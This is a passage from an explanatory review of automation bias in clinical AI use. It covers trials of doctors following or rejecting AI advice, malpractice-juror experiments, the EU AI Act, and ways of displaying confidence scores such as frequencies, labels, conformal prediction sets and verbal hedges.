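A large trial suggests that such errors don't outweigh the benefits in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (José Daniel Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). Readers may still have missed some cancers because the program didn't mark them, but they found more cancers overall.

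### Comparing the same people with and without wrong advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) already provides the basic comparison, between each person's answers before and after wrong advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. Participants decided whether the eardrum in each of 21 photographs was normal, had fluid behind it or had an acute infection. They then saw the photographs again in a different order, with a probability for each diagnosis. The researchers had made up the probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis on 18 photographs and a wrong one on three.

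On those three photographs, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. Participants whose first answer was correct changed it in 174 of 322 cases (54%).

Some of those changes would have happened without the advice. Participants also changed a right answer in 284 of the 3,132 cases (9%) where the AI's advice matched it. People don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice, and they are probably less consistent on hard photographs. The three photographs with wrong advice were hard, since participants had rated their confidence at 3.2 out of 6 before seeing any advice, compared with 4.0 for the others. A group that saw the photographs twice without advice would have shown how many answers change anyway.

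The 9% figure is uncertain because the study's text says participants were right 75% of the time with the AI, while the counts in its decision table imply 70%. The mismatch affects only the photographs for which the AI gave correct advice, so the 54% figure seems reliable.

In the best-known experiment on radiologists, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists did not read any of the mammograms without a suggestion.

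| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-percentage-point gap for inexperienced radiologists in the first row includes both what they gained from right advice and what they lost from wrong advice. If they would have rated 55% of both sets of mammograms correctly on their own, right advice added about 25 points and wrong advice took away about 35. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest. A better design would show each mammogram with right advice to some readers, with wrong advice to others and with no advice to a third group.

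A randomised trial in Pakistan came closer to this, because everyone diagnosed the same six written cases. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Half were offered error-free recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% chose to consult the model.

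Physicians in the group with errors scored 14 points lower for diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 18 percentage points less often. These are averages over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, their reasoning scores differed by an average of about 28 points on the other three. Nobody worked without the model, however, so part of this difference is due to the help that physicians would have received from a correct recommendation.

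The measured size of the bias also depends on the denominator researchers use. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then to do so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 cases, an expert who had been right the first time moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell.

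Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, because wrong advice overturned an expert's right answer in 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI. The 560 include every case in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, where this couldn't happen. The 7% is therefore not the share of right answers that experts gave up when the AI was wrong. The same calculation would give a rate of only 3% for the eardrum study, although participants there gave up more than half of their right answers when the AI contradicted them.

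Some of the 38 changes may also be due to chance. An expert's estimate could move from 24% to 26% over two weeks, and so cross the line, without any advice. The experts also moved to the AI's side in another 29 cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right.

A hospital should record how well staff work alone before it introduces an AI program, because using the program may change their performance. Sánchez's review describes a Polish study of doctors checking the bowel for precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres adopted an AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. Other things may have changed in that time, but if the doctors became worse at working alone, comparing their results with and without AI after adoption would make the AI look more helpful than it is.

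### When people follow wrong advice

The mammography experiment gives the strongest evidence that inexperience contributes to automation bias. All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though even the very experienced were wrong on more than half of those mammograms.

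The eardrum study is less clear. On the three photographs with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 35% to 17% among medical students and from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years' experience. The doctors lost slightly more percentage points but remained more accurate because they had started higher. They also lost a smaller share of their right answers, about a third compared with half for the students. Among the pathology experts, those with more than 15 years' experience gave the AI less weight than those with under five, by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it), although only two of the 28 experts had under five years' experience.

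**Time pressure.** Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The average weight participants gave the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, but they abandoned 19 right answers after wrong advice with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, that difference could easily be chance.

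Relying more on the AI when time is short can also be sensible. When the experts worked without AI, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 points to 15.3, while the AI's estimates stayed the same, so the experts had good reason to give the AI more weight. Earlier studies conflict on whether people rely more or less on automation under time pressure, and a countdown on one image may not have the same effect as a long list of waiting patients.

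Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which would have made the supposed AI look credible. But every radiologist saw the same opening run, so the experiment can't show whether that run made them less careful afterwards. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis* describes a study that did vary the order of correct and incorrect suggestions, and the order made no difference to whether physicians accepted later ones.

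This is therefore the least well supported of the suggested causes. Months of reliable advice might have more effect than advice on ten mammograms. The radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham followed came to reject fewer of a program's findings, but the reason is unclear.

In the logic puzzles described earlier, people gave up right answers more often when wrong advice had a high-confidence label. The clinical studies in this section can't confirm that, because none of them varied the confidence score while keeping the case the same.

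However, a low score may protect against mistakes. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the median reader correctly cleared 21% of the healthy patients whom the program had wrongly marked when reading without AI, and 39% when reading with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of the mammograms, which had two marks with a score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without AI, but only two did when they could see the marks and scores. The low scores may have reassured them, but this is a single example, and the readers were also seeing the mammogram for the second time.

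Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that showing the probability of each output could help reduce automation bias. That should work when a wrong recommendation has a low score, but a high score on a wrong recommendation could increase the bias.

Automation itself may not be the main cause of automation bias. Sánchez's review cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. At least part of what researchers call automation bias is probably a general tendency to take advice when unsure.

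### When people reject right advice

Other professionals make the opposite mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 doctors who examine the gullet with a camera watched 96 videos of patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the gullet's lining that can lead to cancer. The doctors judged whether early cancer or precancerous tissue was present. The AI laid a heat map over suspicious areas.

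Some of the doctors judged the videos alone first and then with the AI. According to the published counts, their accuracy rose from 69% to 74%, while the AI was right 85% of the time. In 240 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and the doctor kept the wrong answer in 154 of them. Doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice in only 20 cases. Underreliance therefore led to far more wrong diagnoses than overreliance did.

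According to the abstract, 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. But the paper's table shows that the 9% is 11 of the 122 answers that doctors changed, and in all 11 the doctor moved away from correct advice. Doctors gave up 31 (4%) of the 710 diagnoses that were right at first.

Doctors can also neglect good advice from a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for difficult written cases. According to Sánchez's review, the physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

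The next table compares the Barrett's and eardrum studies with the prostate scans from the study by Chen and colleagues.

| Who took part | Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | Gave up a right first answer for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, prostate scans | 27% | 11% |
| Doctors, Barrett's oesophagus | 36% | 29% |
| Doctors and students, eardrums | 51% | 54% |

People who accepted more right advice also accepted more wrong advice, so much of the difference between the studies is in how readily people followed the AI. Several features of the studies could explain that difference.

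People who give an AI too little weight can still follow it when it is wrong if they were already unsure of their own answer. Suppose a radiologist gives an AI's evidence as little weight as Agarwal and colleagues estimated, when that evidence should multiply the odds of pneumonia by 13.5. If she starts at 10%, she moves to 22% and still reports clear lungs. If she starts at 45%, she moves to 62% and reports pneumonia, although independent evidence of that strength should have taken her to 92%. If the AI is wrong, a study that records only yes-or-no answers will count her switch as overreliance, even though she underweighted the AI's evidence.

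People should therefore seem gullible when they are unsure and stubborn when they are confident. The eardrum study fits this, since the wrong advice came on photographs that participants already found difficult. In the pathology experiment, experts who were more confident working alone relied slightly less on the AI, though the effect was borderline (*p* = 0.050). Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, but agreeing with it may have made them more confident.

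The studies differ in whether participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw it without first recording their own answer, while the doctors in the Barrett's study had already judged each video. The eardrum study falls somewhere in between, because participants answered all 21 photographs and then saw them again in a new order, when they may have forgotten their first answers.

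A first answer may be hard to change even if the AI helped to produce it. In another part of the Barrett's study, doctors judged the videos with the AI first and then without it. Their confidence fell without the AI, but their accuracy didn't. They may have repeated their earlier answers, or they may have learned what to look for.

**The form of the advice.** Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had to choose a category, and the AI gave them one they could copy. Roser and colleagues' doctors saw a heat map, which needs more interpretation. When asked why they had disregarded the AI, some could only say that it "did not feel right". The map stayed in place on some videos and flickered on others, which may have worked like a confidence score. It was stable in 82% of the cases where doctors corrected a wrong answer, but in only 38% of those where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Doctors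 may have trusted a steady map more, though a steady map was probably also more likely to be right.

The error rate can't explain why participants behaved so differently in the Barrett's and eardrum studies, because the advice was wrong about equally often in both (15% and 14%). It does affect which mistake does more harm, since users of a more accurate AI have more chances to reject correct advice and fewer to follow wrong advice.

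The error rate could matter more in daily work. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, which gave radiologists many chances to notice a problem. A program that is wrong once in 50 cases gives its users little reason to keep checking, and clinicians often don't learn which of their decisions were wrong. A short experiment with many errors could therefore overstate or understate automation bias.

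These studies differ in several of these features at once, and also in task and profession, so comparing them can't show which feature matters most. A hospital can vary one feature at a time, for example by asking half of its staff to record an answer before they see the AI's.

### Legal pressure to agree with the AI

A doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong may be easier to sue. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November report for the news site Axios, describes mock-juror experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. The main study, published in 2025, had 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan.

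When the radiologist missed an abnormality that the AI had flagged, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed and 78.7% for the lung cancer. When the AI had missed it too, the figures were 50.0% and 63.5%, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing something an AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

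When jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who blamed the radiologist in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later experiment in which 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice.

This gives doctors a reason to go along with an AI's positive findings, but the experiments tested jurors, not doctors. Bernstein worries that radiologists will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves, which Sánchez's review calls an untested hypothesis. The experiments also covered only missed abnormalities, so they don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and harmed a patient with needless treatment.

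A doctor who follows an AI out of fear of being sued isn't quite showing automation bias, because she may have weighed all the evidence. Suppose missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, so that she should order a follow-up scan when the probability of disease is above 33%. If the threat of a lawsuit makes missing a disease the AI flagged three times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold falls to 25%. At a probability of 30%, she now orders the scan only because the AI flagged something, though she doesn't believe the flag any more than before.

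A hospital can find out why staff follow wrong advice by asking them for a probability as well as a decision. If the advice changes the probability, they found it convincing. If it changes only the decision, they are responding to the consequences of disagreeing. In that case, teaching them about automation bias won't help, but protection from liability might. The American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients.

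### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text describes this bias as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for unexpected performance. This awareness requirement does not limit how often staff may follow wrong advice.

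It doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it. According to National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm COBALT. A program that reads chest X-rays would normally fall under the later date.

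*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for placing this duty on the companies that provide a system, because this gives too little attention to the design and setting that cause the bias. The criticism fits the evidence on causes. A company can warn radiologists about automation bias, but the hospital decides how long they have for each film and whether they record their own reading first.

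Awareness also didn't prevent the mistakes in the ChatGPT trial. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and the inserted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without the course.

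## Choosing how the score is displayed

A radiologist who reads "pneumonia, 72%" could see the same information as a frequency, a label, a range, a list of possible diagnoses or a sentence. These formats differ in how long they take to read and what they leave out, and the choice of format can change which recommendations she follows.

### Percentages and frequencies

A percentage is short and easy to audit, but users can't tell from "AI confidence: 72" what the 72 measures. A frequency, such as "right on 72 of 100 films with this score", makes that clear.

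*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared percentages and frequencies with 50 people who had no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Participants judged 15 photographs of moles and melanomas, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. One group saw no confidence score, and the others saw a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency. Participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI, which was right on 12 of the 15 photographs.

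People who saw frequencies switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher. In the other three groups, switching had no detectable relation to confidence. But frequencies didn't clearly protect people from bad advice. When the AI contradicted a correct answer, people switched in 12 of 21 cases with frequencies, 14 of 23 with calibrated percentages and 8 of 18 with no score, differences that could easily be chance. One of the AI's three errors was a melanoma it called benign with a raw confidence of 94%, which would look high in any format.

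The frequency display also explained what the score meant, while the percentage display gave only a number. For a score of 72%, people read that the AI would classify 72 of 100 similar samples as benign, and that 51 of those 72 really would be. People may have responded to this explanation and not to the format. Each group also had only 12 or 13 people. The wording is confusing too, since a reader could take the chance that a mole is benign to be 72%, 71% (51 out of 72) or 51%. "Right on 72 of 100" would be clearer.

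Showing the score as a frequency takes more text and requires an accurate description of the comparison group. A calibrated 72% describes films that received the same score, which may be nothing like the film on the screen. The phrase "films like this one" suggests a more specific group.

### Labels and ranges

"High", "medium" and "low" are quicker to read than numbers, and people do act on them, as they did in the logic puzzles. The drawback is that someone other than the user has chosen the cut-offs. Suppose "medium" covers scores from 60% to 85%. A radiologist who would be right on 75% of such films should follow the program at 84% and keep her own answer at 62%, but both scores get the same label. Moving the cut-off to 75% would fix this for her but not for a trainee who is right on 65%. Labels therefore suit a team whose members are about equally accurate, or a fixed rule such as "a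 second reader checks every low".

A range can mean two things. In "Pneumonia, 72% (62–80%)", it could show how precisely the hospital knows how often recommendations with this score are right. If 72 of 100 past recommendations were right, the true rate probably lies in that range, and 1,000 past cases would narrow it to 69–75%. The range is useful to whoever audits the program but rarely to the radiologist, because the expected harm from treating or not treating depends on the average probability, not the range's width.

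When the program estimates a quantity, a range is more useful than a single figure with a confidence percentage. An obstetrician who sees "30 weeks, probably 28 to 32" can check whether a decision that depends on the age of the fetus would change at either end of the range, which she couldn't do with "30 weeks, 72% confident".

### Performance on similar past cases

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue that physicians need to know how the AI performed on earlier cases resembling the current one. They base this on an experiment with 272 people that tested five ways of telling users how well an AI performs. Reporting its performance on similar cases improved participants' decisions, though participants did not report understanding the system better. The researchers call this information especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Stating the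 AI's overall accuracy, which they call the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions.

The study appears to be the one Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Predictions*, which has the same number of participants and shares four authors with the later article. Its participants were US adults recruited through the site Prolific, not physicians, and their average age was 37. They guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000. They did 10 practice cases and 40 paid ones, and learned the right answer after each.

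One of the five groups had no AI. The other four saw the AI's answer. Of these, one saw only the answer, one had been told beforehand that the AI was 80% accurate, one also saw a confidence score, and one also saw the AI's accuracy "for similar individuals". To produce that last figure, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the AI's mistakes. The tree sorted people by characteristics such as age and education, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about people in the same group.

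The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose four where the score and the similar-case figure were both below 80%, a fair warning, and four where both were above 80%, a false reassurance. The accuracy figures below are from the paper. The other two columns are estimates for a typical participant, calculated from the paper's regression results.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Followed wrong advice with false reassurance | Followed wrong advice with fair warning |
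|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 84% | 62% |
| Answer, told AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% | 88% | 70% |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 94% | 50% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 91% | 48% |

People shown the ordinary confidence score were slightly more accurate than people shown the AI's accuracy on similar cases, though the difference is well within chance. Both groups were significantly more accurate than people without the AI, but people shown the AI's overall accuracy were not. That doesn't establish that showing similar-case accuracy is better than showing overall accuracy, because the gap between those two groups is 1.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7.

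The claim about confident errors holds only in a weak sense. Seeing the AI's accuracy on similar cases made people more likely to follow wrong advice that came with a reassuring figure than seeing the answer alone did. A confidence score did somewhat more harm, but that difference was not significant either. Both displays did lower reliance on wrong advice when the figure was low, and both raised reliance on right advice.

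It seems reasonable to expect physicians to need case-by-case information too, but the size of the benefit is much less likely to carry over. These participants were nearly as accurate as the AI, which gives a score more room to help, and they got feedback within seconds. They also lacked the expertise to recognise a confident error. A physician may have that expertise, and may also dispute whether the "similar" patients are similar. The choice of groups matters a great deal, and the tree was only 66% accurate at predicting the AI's mistakes on a sample where guessing would get 50%. The researchers also trained the tree on the same data as the AI, which was right 90% of the time on that data and 80% on new cases, so a hospital that copies the idea should calculate the figure from patients the AI has never seen.

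### The full list of diagnoses

A list with a probability for each diagnosis takes only seconds to read, and in the study described earlier, people diagnosed skin lesions more accurately with one. Such a list helps less if the probabilities are poor. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, had 135 people sort distorted pictures into 16 categories. Some saw only the AI's top answer, and others saw all 16 categories shaded green, darker where the AI was more confident. The shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% when the AI was better than people at the task. It lowered the odds by 23% when the AI was much worse than people, and made no significant difference when the AI was about as good.

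Users of the least accurate AI changed their answers more often when they saw the shading. That AI was also the worst calibrated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of low accuracy from that of misleading scores. A badly calibrated list can suggest several wrong answers where a single recommendation would suggest one.

### Sets that contain the right answer at a stated rate

Conformal prediction turns a list of probabilities into a shortlist of answers, such as "pneumonia or heart failure". The user sees the shortlist and the rate at which such lists should contain the correct answer, for example 90%. The method works with any model and needs only past cases that have confirmed answers and weren't used to train the model.

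1. The hospital takes 19 past films and looks up the probability the program gave to the diagnosis that turned out to be right. It subtracts each from 1 to get a "surprise" score. A film whose true diagnosis got 98% scores 0.02, and one whose true diagnosis got 4% scores 0.96.
2. It sorts the 19 scores from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, rounding up where necessary. Suppose that score is 0.85.
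3. For each new film, the program lists every diagnosis whose surprise score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

| New film | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Tumour | Old scar | Set shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% | Pneumonia |
| B | 72% | 16% | 8% | 4% | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| C | 34% | 28% | 22% | 16% | All four |

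The rule works because a new film from the same mix of patients is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when its score is ranked with the other 19. It has an 18 in 20 chance of landing in the first 18, in which case the set includes its true diagnosis. This holds even if the program's probabilities aren't calibrated, but poor probabilities make the sets larger.

The 90% is easy to misread. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets a set containing diseases B and D, at a level of 95%, to mean "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn against that reading. The 90% rate is an average over all patients and all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. With only 19 films, the long-run rate for the hospital's particular cut-off could be anywhere from about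 74% to 99%. With 999 films, it would be within about two points of 90%.

The average can also hide a group for whom the sets usually fail. Suppose 900 patients have a common disease and 100 have a rare one. If the sets contain the correct disease for 95% of the first group and only 45% of the second, the overall rate is still 90%. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease and related conditions, addresses this with a separate cut-off for each diagnosis. That takes more data. At a target of 95%, a diagnosis with fewer than 19 past cases has no usable cut-off and has to appear in every set.

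Hullman and colleagues also point out that a set doesn't show which of its members is most likely. Film B's set would look the same if pneumonia had a probability of 45% and heart failure 43%. A set suits someone who wants to guard against the worst plausible diagnosis, but a doctor weighing a probable but harmless condition against an improbable but dangerous one needs the probabilities.

### Whether people choose better from a set

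Two large experiments tested these sets with lay people. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 participants one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Participants received either no help, the AI's three most likely answers, or a conformal set that contained the right answer about as often as the three answers did.

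Conformal sets led to more right answers than lists of three in all three tasks. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. The sets were shorter, averaging 2.5 answers on that task. Their size also varied, so a set with one answer showed that the AI's confidence was fairly high, and people did best on those sets.

However, on the emotions task the AI's top answer was right 67% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting it every time. They couldn't, because the display didn't show which answer was the top one. The right answer was in the set 92% of the time, but people often picked a different answer from it. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a paper on cancer models, measures what a set adds with a "rescue rate", the share of the AI's wrong top answers for which the set still contains the right answer. On the emotions task,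 this rate is about 75%, assuming each set included the top answer. Even with a high rescue rate, the user still has to find the right answer in the set.

Unlike Cresswell and colleagues, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets with a single answer and its score, in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 people to label pictures, choosing from 1,000 categories. Accuracy was 41% without the AI, 63% with its top answer and score, 64% with its ten likeliest answers and their scores, and 66% with a conformal set.

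The differences were small overall but larger for some kinds of pictures. On difficult but undistorted pictures with relatively small sets, people were right 74% of the time with the set, 65% with ten answers and 56% with one. With larger sets, accuracy fell to 53%. The researchers also blurred some pictures or added artificial snow or frost, to imitate conditions the AI hadn't trained on. When these pictures were easy, people did best with the single answer, at 90%, against 80% with the set. The table shows the results for the hard ones.

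| Hard, distorted pictures | No AI | Top answer and score | Ten answers and scores | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets (30 answers on average) | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Larger sets (91 answers on average) | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Sets can evidently help people when the AI's first choice is unreliable. But conformal prediction guarantees how often its sets contain the right answer only if new cases come from the same mix as past ones, and distorted pictures don't. The sets here still usually contained the answer because they grew so large, but they may not grow enough with a new scanner or a new disease. Few clinicians would read a list of 30 diagnoses. If there are only four to ten possible diagnoses, a set would be short, but a full list with probabilities would also fit on the screen.

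### Uncertainty in words

Language models can express doubt in words. In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues had people answer medical questions with help from an AI whose answers sometimes began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...". The hedge lowered people's confidence in the AI, and they agreed with it less often. Kim and colleagues reported that accuracy rose because people followed fewer wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) instead describes the result as lower acceptance without better accuracy.

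Higher accuracy alone wouldn't show that a hedge helps people choose the right cases. Suppose a user who rejects an AI's answer is right half the time on her own, and a hedge makes her reject 20 answers out of 100:

| AI's right answers out of 100 | Which 20 she rejects | Right answers lost | Right answers of her own | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | A random 20 | 16 | 10 | −6 |
| 40 | A random 20 | 8 | 10 | +2 |
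| 80 | 20 that include 15 errors | 5 | 10 | +5 |

In the second row, she gains by being more suspicious of a poor AI, even though she can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The hedge helps her find the errors only in the third row. An experiment with many wrong answers can therefore make hedging look useful for an AI that is usually right.

Poelitz and colleagues measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. Their 210 participants judged recordings of a puzzle in which a person described a piece and an AI chose and placed one. Participants who couldn't see the board and read only the AI's original message accepted 78% of its wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and hedged on wrong moves, they accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

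The researchers had put those hedges on moves they knew to be wrong, which no working system could do. In another group, the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, which separated right moves from wrong barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.55). These participants deferred to the hedges without making better decisions, and the researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. On their own, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rarely raised doubts, asking for clarification on 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions.

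A hedge such as "not sure" has to pass the same test as a number: it has to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Instead of leaving the wording to the model, a developer can have the software add "not sure" whenever a checked score falls below a cut-off. A hospital can then audit the phrase like any other label.

### Showing the score only when it is low

Showing only low scores takes less of users' attention and reserves the display for warnings. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, low scores made people less likely to follow wrong advice, while high scores made them more likely to follow it. Hiding the high scores might keep the benefit and avoid the harm.

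But users would soon learn that no warning means a high score, so a blank would reassure them too, but less precisely than a number. If the program hides every score above 80%, a specialist who is right on 90% of such cases can't tell an 82%, where she should keep her answer, from a 98%. Recommendations with high scores are also usually right, and people who don't see those scores may reject more good advice. No group in that experiment saw only the low scores, so the results don't show which effect is larger. The screen should at least distinguish a high score from a missing one, or users will mistake a software fault for a high score.

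### Withholding the recommendation

A stronger option is to give no recommendation when the score is below a threshold. In the calibration example, a doctor did best with Model B by following its advice on the 60 patients marked 95% and using her own judgement on the 40 marked 45%. If the program withholds its advice on those 40, she gets the same result, 81 right out of 100, without interpreting the score.

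That depends on her being better than the AI on the withheld cases. If they are hard for her too and she gets only 16 of the 40 right, the total falls to 73. She would get 75 by always following the program, so withholding does harm. The labelling experiment had examples of both. On the hard, distorted pictures with larger sets, people were more accurate without the AI than with its top answer or ten answers, and no less accurate than with the set. On those with smaller sets, they were almost twice as accurate with the set as without any AI. To decide whether to withhold advice, the hospital therefore has to know how well its staff do on the cases that are hard for the AI.

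Withholding weak recommendations also reduces errors among those still shown, in the example from 25 in 100 to 3 in 60. The doctor then has little reason to check what she sees, although the three remaining errors are among the program's highest-scoring recommendations. When a program marks abnormalities, a blank screen can look like a clear film, so the screen should state that the program has made no recommendation and that this is not a negative result. The doctor also loses any evidence in the withheld recommendation that she could have combined with her own.

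### One recommendation in four formats

The table rewrites "pneumonia, 72%" for film B, assuming that the scores have passed the hospital's checks and that "medium" means 60–85%.

| Format | What the screen shows | What the radiologist can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Pneumonia. The program was right on 72 of 100 past films with this score. | How often to expect an error, but not what the diagnosis would be instead |
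| Label | Pneumonia, medium confidence. | That the chance is between 60% and 85%, if she remembers the cut-offs |
| Full list | Pneumonia 72%, heart failure 16%, tumour 8%, old scar 4%. | How likely each diagnosis is, including her own |
| Conformal set | Pneumonia or heart failure. Sets like this contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients. | Which diagnoses the program considers plausible, but not which is likelier, or that this set is 90% certain |

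If she suspects a tumour, the frequency and the label don't show her what probability the program assigned to it. The set leaves it out, so she could easily conclude that the program has ruled it out. The list shows it at 8%, which may be enough to justify another scan.

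## Training users and arranging the order of work

Even if a hospital chooses a clear format for the score, staff may not know how far to trust it. The hospital can let them learn from experience, make them give their own answer before they see the score, or decide for them which cases the AI should handle. Each option takes time, and staff dislike some of them.

### Learning what a score means

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct a biased confidence score. On each of 50 trials, 200 online participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common, along with its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The AI was right half the time, so a participant who always trusted it would have been correct on 50% of trials.

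Each participant saw one of four kinds of score:

| AI's scores | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI believed 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. The reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants never learned the pattern, meaning they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

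The researchers describe this learning with two quantities. If *c* is the score on the screen and *v* is the chance the user gives the AI of being right, then

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the score. Someone who takes every score at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. After each trial, both change in proportion to the prediction error, which is 1 − *v* if the AI was right and 0 − *v* if it was wrong. The change in *w* is also multiplied by log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)), so extreme scores affect it most.

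Suppose a participant with the overconfident AI starts with typical values of *b* = 0.62 and *w* = 0.6, and the AI shows 90% confidence but is wrong.

1. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20. She computes 0.62 + 0.6 × 2.20 = 1.94, so she gives the AI an 87% chance of being right.
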